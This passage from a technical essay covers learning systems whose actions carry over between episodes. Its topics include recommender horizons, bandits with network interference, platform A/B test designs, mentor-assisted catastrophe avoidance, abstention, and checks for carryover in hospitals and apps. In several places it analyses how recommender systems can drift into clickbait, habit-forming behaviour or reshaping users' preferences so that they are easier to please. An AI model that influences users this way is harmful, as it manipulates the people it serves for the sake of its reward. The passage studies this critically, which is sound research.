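A system with short episodes can still change people by accident. Krueger and colleagues consider this acceptable, and often better than rewarding the system for keeping people as they are, because people also change their minds for good reasons, such as a sound argument.

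The episode boundary protects people only if the objective stops there at every level. A company might train each version of a chatbot on single conversations but keep whichever version brings the most users back. This is roughly what population-based training did in the unit tests, and it could select for habit-forming behaviour that no version was directly rewarded for. The reward within an episode also has to be hard to obtain by harming the user, and thumbs-up ratings did not meet this requirement. Because the learner is designed to ignore carryover, somebody else has to look for it, as the researchers in Niger did when they tested for resistant bacteria.

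### The episode boundary as a blind spot

The argument against short episodes is that they also hide the harmful effects of the learner's influence. On the news site discussed earlier, a learner that optimized only the current recommendation would choose sensational articles, even though they drive readers away. Carroll and colleagues make the same point using clickbait, and note that avoiding it was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

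They conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives them more time to produce a benefit, but it also reveals which kinds backfire.

A longer horizon helps only if the objective measures something worth having in the long run. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) observes that recommender companies moved from optimising clicks to optimising "long-term value", but mostly measured it by retention or continued engagement. Someone who uses an app compulsively scores highly on both measures. The paper describes optimising for people's long-term well-being as an unsolved problem.

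Adding users' preferences to the state, as one might add resistant bacteria, lets the model predict how those preferences will change, but the designer still has to decide which preferences to use for scoring. The same numbers that describe Bob could describe a patient who hates physiotherapy and comes to value it, and most people would welcome the influence in that case. The table shows five of the eight possible objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

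| What scores the system | What the designer needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The immediate reward only | Harm that shows up at once | Clickbait, and a less capable system |
| The person's preferences at each moment | A running measure of them | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| The person's original preferences | A record from the start | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
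| The preferences the person would have had without the system | A model of that other life | Gives up on helping people to improve on it |
| Every preference the person could come to have, each of which must rate the system at least as good as no system | A list of them all | Often permits only doing nothing |

The last objective is the most cautious. It would allow a system to teach someone a language if neither the person they are nor any person they might become would regret it. Bob's original preferences rule out ever showing him a conspiracy theory, so the system has to leave him alone.

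## Designs that restore independence or learn without it

The most direct remedy for carryover is to use a unit large enough to contain it. If resistant bacteria spread within wards but rarely between them, for example, the unit could be a whole ward. The regret formula then includes the infections that one patient's treatment causes in others.

### The price of larger units

As a rough guide, suppose average regret falls like $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of independent units and the worst possible episode has a loss of 1. If each patient is a unit, a hospital with 10,000 patients has an average regret of 0.01. If the units are instead its 50 wards, average regret is 0.14, and the hospital would need 10,000 wards to reach 0.01.

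That comparison slightly understates how much information wards provide, because an average over 200 patients is less noisy than one patient's outcome. Statisticians account for this with the design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of patients per ward and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between wards. If $\rho$ is 0.05, the design effect is about 11. The 10,000 patients then provide as much information as about 910 independent ones, and the rough rate is 0.033.

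Time is a bigger problem. A ward doesn't restart at the end of the year, so it can serve as a fresh episode only once. If all 50 wards start together and run for a year, no fresh wards are left when the results arrive. Running them one after another would take 50 years. Starting ten wards a year for five years would let the learner revise its policy four times.

The wards also have to stay separate, but patients and nurses move between them. Even whole villages may not be separate enough, because children from treated and untreated villages in the Niger trials may have mixed at school.

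### Switching everyone together

Another approach keeps the small units and models how they affect each other. Jia, Frazier and Kallus (2024), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Interference*, study a platform that gives each of $N$ units one of $k$ treatments in each of $T$ rounds. A unit's reward can depend on every unit's treatment, but the treatments of distant units have less effect. The rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round, as long as those changes don't depend on what the learner does. The benchmark is the treatment that would have done best if every unit had received it in every round.

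A switchback policy gives all units the same treatment in each round, so neighbours on different treatments cannot distort a result, and the whole platform behaves like a single unit. Expected regret per unit grows like $\sqrt{kT}$, up to logarithms. Jia and colleagues prove that no policy can improve on this rate in the worst case, however many units there are. This is surprising because more users would seem to offer more to learn from.

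Extra units do protect against an unlucky run of random treatment choices. A switchback policy makes one random choice per round for the whole platform, so an unlucky run affects every unit. Jia and colleagues instead randomize each cluster of neighbouring units separately and learn only from units whose whole neighbourhood received the same treatment. They also redraw the cluster borders at random each round. With fixed borders, a unit at a corner can touch four clusters, and a treatment with a 10% chance in each would reach all four only once in 10,000 rounds on average.

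Suppose there are two treatments, 100 rounds and a million units on a grid, and a treatment affects units up to two steps away. Ignoring constants, the bound on expected regret is about 12 per unit, out of a possible 100, for both switchbacks and clusters. The bound that holds with 99% probability is about 37 for switchbacks and about 12 for clusters.

The model leaves out carryover by assuming that each round's rewards depend only on that round's treatments. Brennan and colleagues point out that real switchback tests have carryover between periods. Holding each treatment for a block of rounds helps if the carryover fades.

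### Networks of people who affect each other

Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Network Interference*, compare the learner with the best treatment plan, which may give different people different treatments. To keep the number of combinations manageable, they assume that each person's outcome depends on the treatments of at most $s$ people, including that person. One of their algorithms assigns treatments at random at first, estimates each person's response to each combination of those $s$ treatments, and then commits to the plan with the best estimated results. A variant works when nobody knows who affects whom, but has higher regret.

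Jamshidi and colleagues later tightened the regret bounds for a known network. With 100 people, two treatments, 10,000 rounds and $s = 4$, their method's bound is at most 400 per person, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with about 2,900 and 4,000 for Agarwal and colleagues' two algorithms for known networks.

The newer bound still doubles with every two people added to the neighbourhood. With $s = 10$ it is 3,200, and with $s = 20$ it exceeds 10,000, the largest possible regret. Much of this growth is unavoidable, because Jamshidi and colleagues prove lower bounds that nearly match for very sparse and very dense networks. A bound of this kind therefore guarantees nothing useful for a ward of 20 patients who all share the same air, unless something simplifies the pattern of effects among them. Choosing the best plan is computationally hard in general, even when all the effects are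 known.

Like the switchback results, these cover only effects within a round, not resistance that builds up over a year.

### Charging each action for its later effects

Xiang, Wang and Cai (2025), in *Foresighted Online Policy Optimization with Interference*, do model lasting effects. People arrive one at a time, and person $t$ receives treatment $a_t$, which is 0 or 1. The outcome is

$$y_t = g(x_t, a_t) + \gamma \sum_{s<t} w_{ts}\,a_s + \text{noise},$$

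where $g$ is the direct effect of the treatment on someone with characteristics $x_t$. The weight $w_{ts}$ describes how strongly person $s$'s treatment reaches person $t$, and $\gamma$ is the size of the effect. The best policy chooses treatment 1 when

$$g(x_t, 1) - g(x_t, 0) + \gamma \sum_{s>t} w_{st} \;\ge\; 0.$$

The last term counts all of the treatment's effects on later people, the good ones in its favor and the bad ones against it. If the sum stops at patient 10,000, the same calculation reproduces the best plan in the earlier two-treatment example, which is to save drug B for the last 2,500 patients. But the theorems don't cover that example, because they require the past's total influence on any one person to stay bounded.

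Xiang and colleagues prove sublinear regret both for policy regret up to round $T$ and for a version that also includes losses the learner has already caused but that will appear only after round $T$. A hospital could use the second definition to count next year's resistant infections as losses caused by this year's prescriptions.

The designer must know every weight in advance, so the algorithm learns how large the spillover is but not whom it reaches or how long it lasts, which are the hard questions for antibiotics. The spillover must also be the same for everyone, and people's characteristics on arrival must come from a fixed distribution, so condition 1 still has to hold. When past treatments have varied too little to estimate $\gamma$, the algorithm gives a run of consecutive people the same treatment, whether or not it suits them.

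### Separating the data in platform tests

Platforms that compare two recommendation algorithms face the narrower problem of shared training data. In the earlier example, the wrong algorithm won a test with shared data. Brennan and colleagues compare three designs that reduce this error.

A data-diverted test assigns users individually but trains each algorithm only on its own users' data. With half the users each, the algorithms have half the data. If the benefit of data shrinks in proportion, the old algorithm scores 0.55 and the new one 0.54, so the test identifies the better algorithm but understates the difference. A new algorithm with only a tenth of the users would look worse than it is because it has less data. The platform can avoid that imbalance by comparing two equally small groups and leaving everyone else out of the test.

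A cluster-randomised test groups people with similar tastes and assigns each group to one of two algorithms. Both algorithms can still train on all the data, but most of the data relevant to a user comes from people assigned to the same algorithm.

| Test design in the example | Measured advantage of the new algorithm | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data | +0.03 | 0.08 |
| Data-diverted, half the users each | −0.01 | 0.04 |
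| Clusters, with 20% of relevant data from other clusters | −0.034 | 0.016 |
| Clusters, with 60% from other clusters | −0.002 | 0.048 |
| Each algorithm serving everyone alone | −0.05 | 0 |

Using clusters is better than data diversion here only if less than half of the relevant data comes from other clusters. It also leaves fewer independent units, which widens the margin of error.

The third design, user-corpus co-diversion, divides the items as well as the users, so each algorithm has its own catalogue. If the full catalogue improves the old algorithm's performance by 0.04 more than the new one's, halving it adds another 0.02 to the error. Still, co-diversion reduced the error most in Brennan and colleagues' main simulation, and clustering reduced it least. The ranking varied with which two algorithms were compared and how strongly users followed recommendations.

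All three designs separate the algorithms from each other but leave a user's second visit linked to the first. Brennan and colleagues intend this, because an algorithm's effect on its own later data is part of what a test should measure.

### Why a small average risk is not enough

A different approach is needed when one action can ruin everything that follows. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, change what the learner tries to maximize. The payoff $\mu_t$ in round $t$ is the probability of getting through that round without a catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable harm, given that none has happened so far. They score the run by the product

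$$\mu_1 \times \mu_2 \times \cdots \times \mu_T,$$

which is the probability of no catastrophe at all.

A learner with a 0.0001 risk of catastrophe per round has an average payoff of 0.9999, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 rounds is $0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or about 37%. An ordinary regret bound of $\sqrt{T}$ is much weaker, because it allows an average loss of 0.01 over the same run. If the risk were 0.01 in every round, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be about $10^{-44}$. For a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the risk per round must stay below about 5 in a million.

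The learner can ask a mentor, such as a supervising doctor, who then shows what to do in the current case. Regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's. Plaut and colleagues want both regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks to approach zero as the planned run gets longer.

To learn anything from the mentor's answers, the learner has to apply them to similar cases. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action in case $x$, they assume

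$$\bigl|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\bigr| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

Using the mentor's advice for case $x'$ in case $x$ therefore adds a risk of at most $L$ times the distance between the cases.

### When asking for help fails

Even with this assumption, there is no general guarantee. Plaut and colleagues prove that if a learner asks the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1, which means that in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe the mentor would certainly have avoided.

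The proof divides the cases into many narrow sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help predict it in the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions, with $L = 1$. The learner asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 0.000025, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe across about 450,000 of them is roughly 1 in 80,000.

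The positive result requires the mentor to follow a policy from a known and fairly simple class. One version requires the class to have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that its policies can label in every possible way. The class of policies of the form "operate if the growth is larger than some cutoff" has a VC dimension of 1. In this version, cases also can't concentrate too heavily in a small region, or an adversary could keep choosing growths right beside the cutoff. If an adversary can choose any cases, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter requirement that rules out even cutoff policies.

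With either assumption, the following algorithm works:

1. The learner keeps a weight for each candidate policy, picks one at random according to the weights, and notes the action it recommends.
2. It looks for a similar past case in which the mentor chose that action.
3. If it finds none close enough, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor does. Otherwise it takes the recommended action.
4. It also asks in some rounds at random, and uses those answers to update the weights.

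If $n$ numbers describe each case, total regret over $T$ rounds falls like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, up to constants and logarithms. With one number per case and a million rounds, these rates give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions. With ten numbers, they give a regret of about 0.52, and the learner asks in 72% of rounds.

### Learning when mistakes are permanent

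A learner can avoid catastrophe without doing its job well. For example, a surgical robot that never operates harms nobody directly. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the method to a learner that must also earn reward in one long run, with no resets and with actions that can permanently close off states. They compare its total reward with what the mentor would earn in a separate run from the same start. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, a learner that enters Hell while its mentor enters Heaven therefore has a regret of $T-1$.

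The proof treats leaving the mentor's path as the catastrophe. If the method for avoiding catastrophe keeps total regret below $R$, then the loss of reward is at most $(T+1)R$, roughly as if the learner lost everything after each departure. Since $R$ shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, this loss grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, as does the number of questions. Both are sublinear, even without resets.

If one number describes the state, regret and questions each come to about 3% of the maximum after a million steps, again ignoring constants and logarithms. If ten numbers describe it, each comes to 53%, and reducing both to 10% would take $10^{22}$ steps. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds barely sublinear in such cases and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The algorithm must also observe the full state, which in a hospital would include the bacteria, and it needs a perfect measure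 of how familiar a situation is.

The guarantee only limits how much worse the learner does than its mentor. If doctors give everyone drug B because they haven't noticed the slow rise in resistance, a learner that copies them has zero regret and does the same damage. The theory also assumes that the mentor's policy never changes, but doctors who answer fewer questions each year may get out of practice, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggested.

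An earlier approach by Vanessa Kosoy, delegative reinforcement learning, lets the learner do better than its advisor. The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the world and hands a decision to the advisor when it can't find an action that is safe under every hypothesis it still considers plausible. The advisor's action then helps rule out some hypotheses. The advisor must never take a catastrophic action but only has to take the best action some of the time. As Plaut and colleagues point out, the method assumes finitely many states, and its regret bound grows in proportion to their number. Updating the hypotheses is also intractable without strong assumptions.

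### Abstaining when there is nobody to ask

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces mentors, who are expensive, with an option to do nothing. In each round the learner receives a case and either abstains, for a reward of exactly 0, or acts, for a reward of at most 1. The paper drops the usual cap on a single loss, so the reward for acting can be arbitrarily negative. The learner is told that acting is beneficial in one familiar kind of case and that rewards change gradually as cases become less familiar.

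Many standard algorithms try everything once, which can be disastrous. Liaw and Plaut show that if very unfamiliar cases are common enough, a learner that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. If every case is very unfamiliar, even a cautious learner can't safely find out whether acting would help, and no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

The algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar case, and stops acting wherever the evidence already shows harm. Its regret is sublinear if the cases are independent draws from a fixed distribution. This assumption rules out carryover between units, so the method protects against a terrible outcome in one unit but not against actions that make later units worse. The method also requires that doing nothing be safe, which it isn't for a patient with sepsis.

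### Checking for carryover

All these designs depend on assumptions about where carryover goes. Context swapping also leaves the carryover in place and removes only the learner's gain from it. A deployer therefore needs ways to check for carryover.

One way to test whether patients are independent episodes is to vary the treatment earlier patients receive, then give later patients the same one. A health system could randomly assign some hospitals to antibiotic A and others to antibiotic B for a period, then give the next patients in both groups A. If A works less well in the hospitals that used B first, the earlier choice of drug affected later patients. Randomising patients within one hospital wouldn't show this, because both groups would share the same bacteria.

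This check can find large effects that stay local, but it is poor at detecting slow ones. In the two-treatment example, 1,000 uses of B lower A's success rate from 70% to 68%. Detecting that difference with 80% probability takes about 8,400 patients in each group, and more if outcomes vary between hospitals. After 5,000 uses, the rate is 60% and about 350 patients per group are enough to detect the drop, but half the planned deployment is already over.

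A cheaper version uses differences in exposure that already exist, as Brennan and colleagues did with untreated countries. A hospital group could check whether wards that don't use its system get worse when they receive many transfers from wards that do. Such a decline would only be a warning, because wards that receive many transfers may differ in other ways.

The deployer can also keep a comparison population where the system is never used. If outcomes decline where the system runs but hold steady in the comparison population, passive drift is a less likely explanation. The comparison can reveal a slow decline that affects every patient in a hospital equally. But one comparison hospital is a single unit, however many patients it has, and its outcomes may change for unrelated local reasons. The system's effects can also spread there. News of a scandal it caused would reach the comparison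 hospital's patients, and resistant bacteria might reach them too. The comparison would then understate the harm.

Finally, the deployer can follow people after their episodes end. A hospital could record resistant infections in the six months after discharge, and a chatbot company could ask users later how its advice worked out. The follow-up has to include people who left, since they may be the ones who were harmed. It can reveal delayed harm that the original reward missed, but not harm to people outside the records or harm that appears after the follow-up ends. Rare harm is also easy to miss. If none of 10,000 patients develops a particular complication, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000.
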